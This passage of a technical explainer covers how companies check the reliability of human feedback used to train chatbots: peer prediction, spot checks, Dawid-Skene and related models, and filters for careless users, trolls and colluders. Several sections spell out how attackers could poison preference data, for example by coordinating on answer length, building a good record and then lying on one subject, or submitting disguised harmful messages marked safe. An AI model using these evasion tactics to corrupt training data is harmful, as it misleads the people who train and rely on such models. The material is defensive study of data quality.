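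These models describe someone who wants to be paid for as little effort as possible. But losing a small bonus won't stop an attacker from lying on the one subject he cares about.

### Paying people to agree

Peer prediction needs no known answers, because the company pays each person according to how her answers relate to other people's. In its simplest form, two people judge the same item and both earn a bonus if their answers match. If the other person is honest, answering honestly is usually the best way to match. But if the other person always says "A", the best way to match is to say "A" too, regardless of the item.

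Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in a 2014 experiment, *Trick or Treat*, on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each round, every player in a group of three or four secretly received one of two kinds of sweet and told a clown which kind they had. Their pay depended on how their claim compared with the other players' claims. Under one payment rule, honest players would average $0.91 a round, while players who all claimed the same sweet would earn $1.20 or $1.50, depending on which sweet they chose. The players couldn't talk to each other, but they could see earlier claims.

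When the rules made coordination more profitable than honesty, most players coordinated on an uninformative answer. The researchers then tried rules that removed the simplest forms of coordination or made them pay less than honesty. Players stopped coordinating in those ways but still weren't truthful. Without peer prediction, most players consistently told the truth. The game isn't a close model of annotation work, because honesty took no extra effort and the instructions presented lying as acceptable. But it does show that people can find a profitable lie without discussing it with each other.

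Newer payment rules subtract the agreement that two people would reach by chance. If everyone always says "A", they always match, but they would match on unrelated items too, so they earn nothing. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, explain how people can get around this by coordinating on something easy to see. For chatbot answers, that could be length. Suppose the longer of two answers is equally likely to appear on the left or the right. Two people who always choose it match every time, against 50% by chance, so they score 0.50. Two honest annotators who are each 80% accurate match 68% of the time and score 0.18. The researchers prove that when such easy-to-see signals exist, no scheme can guarantee that honesty pays best if it uses only people's reports and has no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed.

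Colluders can also agree to swap the labels, so that "A" means "B". Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that in a large class of schemes, truth-telling can never pay strictly more than every such swap. They also give a scheme in which honesty pays at least as much as swapping, and more than other strategies that everyone shares. A company using it would still need outside information to know that the colluders had not swapped the labels.

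A trusted person can supply that information. The simple scheme that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prefer compares a random share of each person's answers with a trusted rating, pays for agreement, and pays a flat rate for the rest. Nobody's pay depends on other people's answers, so colluding gains nothing. They also prove that this scheme needs fewer trusted ratings than combining checks with peer prediction, under a condition that all the applicable schemes they knew of satisfied. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem's assumptions already make peer prediction equivalent to no checks, so the combination could hardly have needed fewer ratings. The objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't restore a guarantee to peer prediction without checks.

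Checks have to come with high stakes if they are rare. Suppose reading two answers carefully takes two minutes, which is worth $0.50 to someone earning $15 an hour. It raises her chance of matching the trusted rating from 50% to 90%. If the company checks 5% of items, careful reading pays only if a match earns more than

0.50 / (0.05 × 0.4) = $25

extra. At a checking rate of 20%, the figure is still $6.25, which is far more than the work itself pays. Companies can avoid such bonuses by threatening dismissal, because an annotator who fails a check then stands to lose all her future earnings from the job.

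### When most of the raters may be unreliable

Majority votes fail when most of the voters are dishonest, but a company can still recover good data by doing a little of the rating itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager with n raters and n items, each item with a quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the raters is reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and on average judge items as the manager would. The rest can do anything, including coordinate with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager wants to find the best share β of the items and will accept a loss of ε in their average quality.

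With at least 99% probability, their method succeeds if each rater judges at least about

k = 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

randomly assigned items, and the manager judges about

k₀ = log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

items. Both formulas leave out a constant multiplier. Neither number depends on n, so a dataset a thousand times larger, with a thousand times as many raters, takes no more of the manager's time.

The method depends on reliable raters resembling one another. The ratings form a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, mostly empty because nobody rates everything. The algorithm fills in each rater's probable list of best items. It tries to match the ratings people gave while limiting the table's "nuclear norm", which forces the rows to follow a few shared patterns. It also lets each rater name only a share β of the items as best. Without that rule, a spammer who gave top marks to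 half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who praised only the best tenth.

The reliable raters' rows should then be nearly identical and form one large group. If a quarter of the raters are reliable, there can be at most four separate groups of that size. The manager rates a few random items, and the algorithm averages the quarter of the rows that best fit those ratings to choose the final set. Reliable raters can be a minority because the manager only has to recognise their group, which doesn't need a majority.

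The manager's own ratings are essential when fewer than half of the raters are reliable. Attackers could copy the honest group's behaviour exactly but shuffle which items they praise. Both groups would then look equally consistent, and no one could identify the honest group from the raters' ratings alone.

The workload is the practical difficulty. The table below takes the omitted constants as 1, although the true ones may be much larger.

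| Reliable share α | Share of items wanted β | Loss accepted ε | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2,400 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80,000 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 160,000 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 800,000 | 5,300 |

The manager's share is often manageable, but almost nobody will rate 10,000 items for one project, and halving the accepted loss multiplies each rater's work by 16. Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for raters can probably be improved. They mention a formula that might be provable and would reduce the 10,000 in the second row to about 35, but they leave the question open. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that a small amount of trusted rating can defeat a dishonest majority than as a guide to how many labels to buy.

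The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the chosen items. If the method selects 1,000 items and ε is 0.1, as many as 100 could be worthless even if the manager could have chosen perfect ones. Hillel and colleagues needed only 100 false ratings to change a chatbot's multiple-choice answers, so an attacker with one narrow target could succeed without exceeding the permitted loss.

### Contractors who used AI

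As an example of these checks in a real labelling workforce, Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (404 Media, September 2026) reports that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI dismissed several of them for having AI do their work. The contractors were hired to rate and criticise chatbot answers, and their contracts required human judgment. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught".

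According to an internal document that Cox obtained, other contractors reviewed the work and looked for AI use. The document told them not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. Contractors said reviewers looked for signs such as repeated words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. The document advised reviewers to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue" and told them not to explain their suspicions, since people who know the signs can hide them.

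Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, confirmed that it bans the use of language models on projects and removes people when it verifies a violation. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. The evidence for the scale of the dismissals comes from anonymous contractors. No published figures show how many accusations were wrong or whether the AI-written work affected any model.

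Wrong accusations could be common even if reviewers are good at their job. Suppose 5% of 10,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them while wrongly accusing 2% of the others. They would catch 400 people who used AI and accuse 190 who didn't, so about a third of those dismissed would be innocent. Most of the signs also apply only to written comments, so reviewers couldn't use them to catch an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and clicks on its choice.

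Gold questions would probably miss that annotator too, since a good chatbot can answer easy questions with clear answers. Overlap would hide the problem, because five annotators who consult the same chatbot are no more accurate than one. A company could instead look for annotators who agree with a particular chatbot much more often than they agree with careful people, especially on close comparisons, though it would have to allow for people who share the chatbot's taste without using it.

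Cox interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies. This person said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. Ordinary gold questions should catch someone like this, who would score at most 50% on average and have at most a 5.8% chance of passing the 20-question test.

The contractor dismissed for using AI said they had "felt no joy in the work" and needed a boost. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers, suggests why many might look for shortcuts. Workers reported a median wage of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated time, more than half said it was often too short to do the work accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which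 they lacked adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and it measured what workers reported, not the accuracy of their labels. Still, tight time limits make skimming or asking a chatbot more attractive.

Monitoring can't fix a schedule that makes careful work impossible. If a comparison takes three minutes and the company allows two, the people who fail gold questions will mostly be those who kept to the limit. A company should time a few trusted people before it sets any limit, and pay annotators for time spent training and waiting. If most annotators fail the same gold question, the company should check the question and the instructions before blaming the annotators. It should also keep two sets of gold questions: one whose results annotators can see and learn from, and a secret one for deciding bonuses and dismissals. Anyone the company accuses should get a second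 review by someone who doesn't know about the first.

### Splitting a fixed budget

For training data with random errors, it is usually a mistake to spend most of the money on overlap, even though a majority vote of five people who are each 80% accurate is right 94.2% of the time if their errors are independent. As with flipped labels, labels with an error rate of ε are worth roughly (1 − 2ε)² as much as perfect ones when the comparisons are close. Suppose a company can afford 10,000 judgments from people who are 80% accurate. Collecting one judgment on each of 10,000 comparisons is worth about 3,600 perfect labels, while collecting five on each of 2,000 comparisons and taking the majority is worth about 1,560.

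| Judgments per item | Items | Error rate after the vote | Roughly equivalent perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20% | 3,600 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 10.4% | 2,090 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.8% | 1,560 |

Collecting one judgment on each of many items is much better than collecting several on each of fewer items, because the model can average out random errors across similar items. Overlap is worthwhile where a single wrong label can do harm, as in a test set or on a subject an attacker might target. It also shows which supervisors disagree with each other, which the company needs to know to estimate their reliability without known answers.

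Suppose a company has 100 annotators and a budget for 20,000 of their judgments. An expert's judgment costs ten times as much as an annotator's.

| Use | Cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gold questions | 2,000 | 200 questions with answers that an expert has checked |
| Answering gold questions | 2,000 | 20 for each annotator |
| Random audits | 2,000 | 200 checks of ordinary items, enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about 6 points |
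| Targeted audits | 2,000 | 200 checks of sensitive items |
| Overlap on sensitive items | 5,000 | Five judgments on each of 1,000 items |
| Ordinary items | 7,000 | One judgment on each of 7,000 items |

Gold questions are then 14% of what each annotator sees, and a little under a third of the budget goes to gold questions and random audits. Targeted audits cover more annotators when they use items with overlap, because one expert judgment grades five people. Each annotator labels about 50 sensitive items, and an expert checks about 10 of those. If an annotator lies on five of the 50, there is a 67% chance that the expert checks at least one of the lies. If they lie on ten, the chance is 89%. One wrong answer doesn't prove that an annotator is lying, but the expert can use it to decide where to look next.

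The company should adjust the split based on the results of the first weeks of checking. If most annotators pass the gold questions easily and the random audits find few errors, it can move money from both into ordinary items or targeted audits. If the audits find many errors by annotators who passed, the gold questions are too easy or annotators have learned to recognise them, and the company should replace them before buying more labels. For questions of taste, it should replace most of the gold questions and random audits with repeated comparisons, which don't penalise people for disagreeing with the expert. The company can't set tests or assign items for public ratings, so nearly all of the checking budget there has to go to audits.

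## Estimating how reliable each supervisor is

When several people judge the same items, a company can estimate how accurate each of them is even if nobody knows the right answers. In the 1970s, statisticians found a way to estimate the right answers and each person's accuracy together, although each estimate depends on the other. Most later methods build on this approach. The approach suits a stable group of annotators who each label many of the same items, but feedback on chatbots often comes from other kinds of people and in other ways.

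### Grading people without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where any entry may be wrong and the patient's true condition is not recorded. Their model gives each item an unknown true label and each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator gives each answer for each true label.

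A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy score. Suppose an annotator recognises 95% of unsafe messages but also calls 30% of safe ones unsafe. Her "safe" label multiplies the odds that a message is safe by 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, while her "unsafe" label multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by only 0.95 / 0.30 ≈ 3.2. If an annotator marks everything safe, safe and unsafe messages are equally likely to get that label, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change.

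If the company knew the matrices, it could calculate the chance that an item's true label is t by multiplying

π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × C₃(t, y₃)

and dividing by the sum of the same product over all possible labels. Here π(t) is how common label t is, y₁ is the first annotator's answer, and C₁(t, y₁) is how often she gives that answer when t is true. Multiplying is only right if the annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed.

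Suppose three annotators are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time on questions with two equally common answers. The best one chooses A and the other two choose B. Her answer multiplies the odds for A by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, while each of theirs multiplies the odds for B by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or 2.25 together. The odds for A are therefore 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1, so A is right with probability 0.8. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time, compared with 90% for the best annotator alone, so the company would do better to follow her.

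The company doesn't know the accuracies, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the accuracies. It starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and counts how often each annotator agrees with it. It then uses these rates to calculate new probabilities for the labels, uses those probabilities to update the rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. The table shows this for the same three annotators with a very large number of items.

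| Round | Estimated accuracy: best annotator | Estimated accuracy: the other two | Chance that the best one is right when both others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 4 | 77% | 66% | 48% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The majority vote makes the two weaker annotators look more reliable than they are, because each of them helped to form it. The algorithm takes six rounds to start favouring the best annotator and many more to reach the true figures. Dawid and Skene call the procedure, known as expectation-maximisation or EM, "slow but sure". Every round improves the fit, but the procedure can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of EM's solutions is hard to characterise in general.

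The information about accuracy comes from how often each pair of annotators agrees. For an annotator with accuracy p, let her edge over guessing be e = 2p − 1. With two equally common answers,

2 × agreement rate − 1 = (edge of one) × (edge of the other)

The best annotator agrees with each of the other two 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time, so the products of their edges are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The square of the best annotator's edge is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so her edge is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%.

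This calculation needs at least three people, because two people have only one agreement rate between them, which isn't enough to determine two accuracies. It also needs many shared items. With 600, chance could easily raise the weaker pair's agreement from 52% to 54%, and the calculation would then put the best annotator's accuracy at 78%. Distinguishing 52% agreement from the 50% expected of guessers takes about 2,500 items.

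### Hard items and people who guess

Dawid and Skene's model treats all items with the same true label as equally difficult. An expert who takes the hard cases can therefore score lower than a novice who takes the easy ones. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, introduced in 2009, adds a difficulty for each item:

P(annotator i labels item j correctly) = sigmoid(αᵢ × βⱼ)

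Here αᵢ is the annotator's ability and βⱼ is how easy the item is. An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1.

In a simulation with 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's model and 11.2% for majority vote. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad labellers as 25 to 1. It must have been the reverse, because good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images, and a majority of 48 such labellers would almost never be wrong. The simulation is therefore evidence that these models can find a few experts in a poor crowd. On real photographs of smiles, which certified experts had also judged, GLAD was right 78% of the time and majority vote 72%.

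Ability in GLAD can be negative, meaning that the person tends to give the wrong answer. The algorithm then counts their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. This worked when Whitehill and colleagues added up to 750 mostly reversed labels to about 3,600 real ones. It is less attractive on questions of value, where a sincere minority that disagrees on most items would have its objections counted as support.

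*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) models guessing instead. For each item, a hidden variable represents whether the annotator tries. She tries with probability θ, and the model assumes that she then always finds the right answer. Otherwise she answers from personal habit, such as clicking the first option, regardless of the item. If she tries on 80% of two-choice questions and clicks at random on the rest, she is right 90% of the time. MACE can't represent a person who knows the answer and gives the opposite, so it ignores liars' answers where GLAD would reverse them. Ignoring these answers wastes some information but does less harm than reversing them when the supposed liar is honest.

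Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied answers. With the better of two training methods, its scores correlated with people's true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. Counting how often each person agreed with the others gave correlations of 0.73 to 0.81. The labels improved much less. Their accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on one task and from 93% to 94% on another, and did not improve on the third, where majority vote was already 99% right. When each item has ten labels and most of the people are competent, a company gains more from knowing whom to rehire than from the corrected labels.

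### Reliability in preference labels

In preference training, the hidden quantity is a score for each answer. The simplest way to add reliability is to put a factor β for each annotator inside the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

A β of 0 means that the person chooses at random, and higher values mean that their choices follow the scores more closely. During training, β also limits the person's influence. A label from someone with a β of 0.1 can push the scores with a strength of at most 0.1, however badly it contradicts them.

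Another formula describes people who either pay attention or click at random:

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + η × (p − ½)

where p is the chance that a careful person prefers A, and η is the share of the time that this person is careful. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers 10% of the time amounts to setting η at 0.9 for everyone.

The two formulas disagree most about easy comparisons, as the table shows.

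| Lead of the better answer | Careful person | β = 0.5 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 3 points | 95% | 82% | 77% |
| 6 points | 99.8% | 95% | 80% |

A low β describes a supervisor who tries but can't see small differences, while a low η describes one who isn't reading and will get one obvious comparison in five wrong. A company can tell the two apart by looking at a supervisor's errors on comparisons with a clear answer.

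Both formulas usually give each person one number for all subjects. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that an annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. They describe newer models that let β vary with the type of prompt, and methods that use β to choose which annotator to ask next.

### Reliability-guided preference optimisation

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate reliability before training a chatbot. They convert each annotator's judgment into "A is better", "tie" or "B is better", and run Dawid and Skene's algorithm with a three-by-three matrix for each annotator. They drop the comparisons that come out as ties and train on the rest, giving less weight to those on which reliable annotators disagreed. The weighting is mild, since a three-to-two vote among equally reliable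 annotators counts 58% as much as a unanimous one.

The researchers trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with three preference methods on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and part of HelpSteer2 supplied another 11,824. Other models then judged the answers against those of older versions of GPT-4. Adding reliability improved 32 of the 36 results and lowered four. With DPO on MultiPref, the smaller gains and losses look like this:

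| Training data for the 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate on hard questions | Win rate on general questions, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators equal | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Least confident comparisons removed | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Consensus weights without reliability-based labels | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Reliability-based labels without consensus weights | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Both | 46.6% | 38.3% |

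Most of the benefit comes from the estimated labels, but some probably comes from discarding disputed comparisons. The new method raised the share of ties in MultiPref from 12% to 29%, and removing the comparisons annotators felt least sure about achieved half of the gain on hard questions on its own.

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave which label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as a person, attributing every first label to "annotator 0". They found consistent differences between positions, and the method still helped. But if different people occupied the same position on different items, the estimated reliability doesn't describe any one person. If an attacker's labels were scattered across six positions, all six would get middling reliability scores. Without annotator identities, the method may still be useful for filtering disputed comparisons, but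 it can't protect against a bad annotator.

The MultiPref scores have two other limits. Most annotators scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons. The formula also has no term for difficulty, although Huang and colleagues say the scores allow for it. When a comparison looks evenly split between two answers, an annotator gets half credit for choosing either one, so labelling many disputed comparisons lowers her score.

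### Detecting inattentive users with a weaker model

A company can't check public users with gold questions or shared items, but it can control where the answers come from. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users two answers, one from a strong model and one from a weaker one. If the strong model's answer is better a share μ of the time, a user with attentiveness η should choose it with probability

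½ + η × (μ − ½)

The company needs only the record of which model each user preferred. It doesn't have to read the prompts.

The researchers tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. Each user clicked at random some of the time, and a reward model stood in for careful judgment the rest of the time. The researchers estimated each user's attentiveness, dropped the fifth of users with the lowest estimates, and trained a chatbot on the remaining labels. The table also shows how often two users, one attentive 98% of the time and the other 20%, would be expected to choose the stronger model in 50 comparisons.

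| Chance that the stronger model's answer is better | Choices for it: attentive user | Choices for it: careless user | Chatbot's win rate, all users | Chatbot's win rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 49 | 30 | 58% | 64% |
| 74% | 37 | 27 | 60% | 64% |
| 50% (same model twice) | 25 | 25 | 59% | 59% |

With perfect knowledge of who was attentive, the win rate was 67% in all three cases. When both answers come from the same model, the filter can't distinguish careless users from attentive ones. A wide gap in quality between the two answers makes careless users easy to spot, but it means showing people many poor answers, and Cai and Li warn that very weak alternatives can make the training data worse.

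The company also has to know μ. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ. Most of their analysis assumes that μ is the same for everyone, which makes users who ask easy questions that both models answer well look less attentive than they are. They suggest grouping users with similar prompts to reduce this error.

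This filter is a promising check for carelessness in public feedback, but it would be easy to fool on purpose. If the stronger model usually writes longer answers, someone who always clicks the longer one will look attentive. An attacker who chooses honestly on every subject except the one they are targeting will also look attentive. The simulations included only inattentive users, so they can't show how the filter would perform against either kind of user.

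### Helpers and trolls

Ju and colleagues at Meta had already studied deliberate trolls in 2022. They built small training sets of 200 messages marked safe or unsafe, with about ten messages per user, and made half of the users trolls. Their filters compared each label with the prediction of a classifier trained on other parts of the data, so they didn't require several users to label the same message. One filter removed every label that contradicted the prediction. Another also removed all the labels of users who contradicted the predictions too often. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean data, which was 4% without trolls.

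| Trolls | No filter | Suspicious labels removed | Worst users removed too | All trolls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Add random noise | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Submit only disguised harmful messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Looking at a user's whole record clearly helped against the first two kinds. Both filters did worse than no filter against the last kind, which Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. They suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of these trolls' messages to learn from, so its predictions were a poor basis for judging users. In a test on 527 messages from real conversations with BlenderBot 3, scoring users as well as messages again found more of the bad messages.

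Later researchers also scored the person giving feedback. Cai and Li do this for preference labels, using the weaker model instead of a classifier as the standard. The gaslight troll remains a problem for any filter that learns its standard from the feedback it is filtering. The attackers in Hillel and colleagues' study, who upvoted false answers on one subject, exploited the same weakness, because a model with no information about that subject provides no basis for identifying their votes as wrong.

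### Why labels alone can't identify the liars

Dawid and Skene's model has a mirror image that fits any set of labels equally well. Take questions with two answers, and let p be each annotator's accuracy and π the share of items whose true label is A. The probability of the labels on one item is

π × P(labels if A is true) + (1 − π) × P(labels if B is true)

Suppose we swap the true label of every item, change every accuracy from p to 1 − p, and change π to 1 − π. Before the swap, an annotator says "A" when the truth is A with probability p. After the swap, the truth is B, so she says "A" by being wrong, which has probability 1 − (1 − p) = p. The same holds for every other answer, so the two terms of the sum change places and the total stays the same. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of these sums over all items, so it stays the same too.

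Imagine two honest people who are right 80% of the time, and three liars who are right 20% of the time. On some item the honest pair says A and the liars say B. If both answers are equally common, the probability of these five labels is

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.2⁵ = 0.164

If the pair were the liars and the other three were honest, the two terms would swap and the sum would still be 0.164. Collecting more items wouldn't help, because both explanations fit every item equally well. For the same reason, the earlier agreement rates gave only the square of the best annotator's edge. An edge of −0.8, or an accuracy of 10%, would fit those rates equally well if the other two annotators were also worse than chance.

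Preference models have the same problem, because reversing the sign of every β and every score leaves the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged. With three possible labels, such as "A", "tie" and "B", there are six equivalent versions instead of two.

Software chooses between the two versions by assuming that most people are better than chance. GLAD starts its estimate of each person's ability at 1, and starting from a majority vote has a similar effect. With three liars out of five, either starting point leads to the wrong version, in which the two honest people are identified as liars with great confidence. Questions with known answers can show which version is correct, and very few are needed because there is only one thing to decide. If the honest people answer one such question correctly and the liars answer it incorrectly, the correct version becomes 1,024 times as likely as its mirror image.

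*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses this approach to combine labels from two language models. Two models alone are too few for the agreement calculation, so the researchers set the algorithm's starting values from 400 human labels and make the mild assumption that each model is usually right. The method still treats the two models' errors as independent, although language models often make the same mistakes.

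### Colluding annotators

Collusion can mislead these models even when most annotators are honest. It violates the assumption, stated in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), that annotators' errors are independent of each other given the true label. Under that assumption, two annotators can agree on every item only if each always gives the same answer to items with the same true label, for example because both are always right or both mark everything safe.

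Three honest annotators, each 80% accurate, might label items alongside two colluders who pick a shared answer at random for each item. The model can treat the honest group's answers as a guide to the truth and the colluders as independent guessers. This makes the labels 1.18 times as probable per item as they would be if all five people were guessing, because it explains why the honest annotators tend to agree. The model can instead treat the colluders' shared answer as the truth, which makes the labels twice as probable per item as under guessing, because it explains why the colluders always match. Over 20 items, the labels become more than 30,000 times as probable under the colluders' version as under the honest one. If everyone labels every item, the honest version fits better than the two colluders' version only when there are at least seven honest annotators of this accuracy.

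An algorithm that starts from the majority vote may still settle on the honest version because it starts nearby. A more thorough search can make this outcome less likely. MACE, for example, runs from 100 random starting points and keeps the solution with the best fit, which here would be the colluders' version unless MACE's other settings prevented it.

Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added fake workers to four real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. When the fake workers answered at random, Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD lost little accuracy. When the fake workers all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each question, both models and majority vote lost accuracy sharply on every dataset.

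Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to workers who answer a large share of the questions. This defence was well matched to their attack, in which the fake workers answered every question. A real attacker could avoid it by spreading the same labels over more accounts. The weighting can also penalise diligent people. It helped on ordinary data from two of the datasets, where the busiest workers tended to be less accurate, but not on the other two.

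### Earning trust and spending it

Weighting supervisors by their estimated reliability also gives an attacker a reason to build up a good record. An attacker who gives 950 correct labels and 50 false ones will have an estimated accuracy of about 95%. On an item from the target subject, that record gives the attacker's false answer odds of 19 to 1. Two honest colleagues who are each 80% accurate have combined odds of 16 to 1, so the attacker outvotes them, whereas they would have won a plain majority vote. With only 10 false labels in 1,000, the attacker looks 99% accurate and outvotes three such colleagues, with odds of 99 to 1 against their 64 to 1.

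The experiments described above don't include anyone like this. Their simulated trolls and careless users behave the same way from the first label to the last, and the models are built on the same assumption. A company that relies on these models alone gives more weight to anyone who has labeled accurately so far, including an attacker who is waiting to mislead it.

Calculating accuracy over recent labels can catch a supervisor who works honestly for months and then starts lying. If the last 50 labels are all lies, accuracy over the last 100 falls to 50%. This doesn't help if the attacker spreads the lies out, so the company should also calculate accuracy by subject. An attacker who lies on all 20 labels about one drug will have very low accuracy on that drug, provided that honest people labelled the same items and the company treats the drug as a separate subject. If the company groups those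 20 labels with 380 honest ones about medicine, the attacker still scores 95%.

Each person has few labels in a narrow subject. Even if the right answers were known, an accuracy estimate based on 20 labels from an honest annotator who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. Subject scores are therefore good for finding people who are wrong nearly every time, as a targeted attacker usually has to be, but too imprecise to rank everyone else well.

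### Accounts, thin records and missing overlap

A paid annotator usually has one account, a contract and thousands of labels, whereas a chatbot user can open a new account in minutes. If new accounts start with an average reliability score, an attacker whose score has dropped can recover it by registering again. Starting new accounts near zero prevents this but also means ignoring most of the public, because most people leave very little feedback. In Han and colleagues' data, users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages, so a typical user would need about 50,000 messages to supply 50 hearts.

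Overlap matters as much as volume. Ueda and colleagues also compared methods while varying the number of labels per item. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, these were the results:

| Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene's model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 84.5% | 89.9% |
| 8 | 89.6% | 92.5% |

With only two labels per item, estimating reliability did slightly worse than ignoring it on this task. On the other three datasets, estimating reliability did better with two labels, and with five or eight it was ahead or less than half a point behind.

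In most other kinds of correction, only one person answers each question. For example, one radiologist edits the concepts for an x-ray, or one user writes a sentence into a revision store. The company can't compare these people unless it asks a second person to repeat some of the work. A developer who changes a training setting may do it only three times a year, which will never provide enough data to judge her reliability statistically.

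### Removing people because of a low score

These models were built to weight people's answers, but companies also use the scores to decide whom to exclude. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this second use in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, with two datasets that still included the spammers whom other checks had identified. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of the work.

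The researchers removed the lowest-scoring annotators according to MACE, a measure of agreement, and another quality score. On the first dataset, removing 2% to 4% of annotators worked best. That is at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers remained. On the second dataset, no method classified annotators more accurately than labeling everyone honest. Removing more than about 5% tended to exclude annotators who sincerely disagreed and to move the average answer away from that of the genuine annotators.

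Most of the spammers gave a similar mix of answers to everyone else. Those who stood out were usually less random than honest people, because they kept giving the same answer. Most of the methods were better at catching simulated spammers who clicked at random than these real ones, which suggests that tests with random clicking, including several of those above, overstate how well a filter will work on real people.

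The company can't use agreement scores to decide when to stop removing people, because, as Hovy and colleagues point out, removing whoever agrees least always raises the scores.

### When to use a reliability model

A reliability model is worth using for paid annotators with stable identities who answer questions of fact or company policy. Each item in the overlapping set should have about five labels, and each person should label at least 50 of these items, preferably several hundred. The company should include some gold questions in the calculation and hold back others to check the result. If it can afford only two labels per item, it should send disagreements to an expert instead of relying on the model to settle them. For public preference ratings, Cai and Li's method is a reasonable filter for carelessness if the company also audits sensitive subjects.

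The signs below suggest that the estimates are wrong.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores change a lot when the algorithm starts from another guess or uses a random half of the items | Too little overlap | Use majority vote until there are more shared items |
| People with high scores fail the gold questions that the company held back | Collusion, a shared false belief or the mirror-image solution | Stop using the weights and have an expert label a random sample |
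| A few accounts have nearly perfect scores and match each other far more often than they match anyone else | Collusion, or annotators using the same chatbot | Count them as one person while investigating |
| Someone with an excellent overall score is wrong in most audits of one subject | Trust earned elsewhere | Ignore the overall score on that subject and recheck all of that person's labels on it |
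| The lowest scores belong mostly to people with few labels | Thin records | Give them a cautious default weight and collect more labels |
| Low scorers give the same answers when asked again | Sincere disagreement, or a consistent false belief | Check facts against a source, and keep the labels on questions of value |
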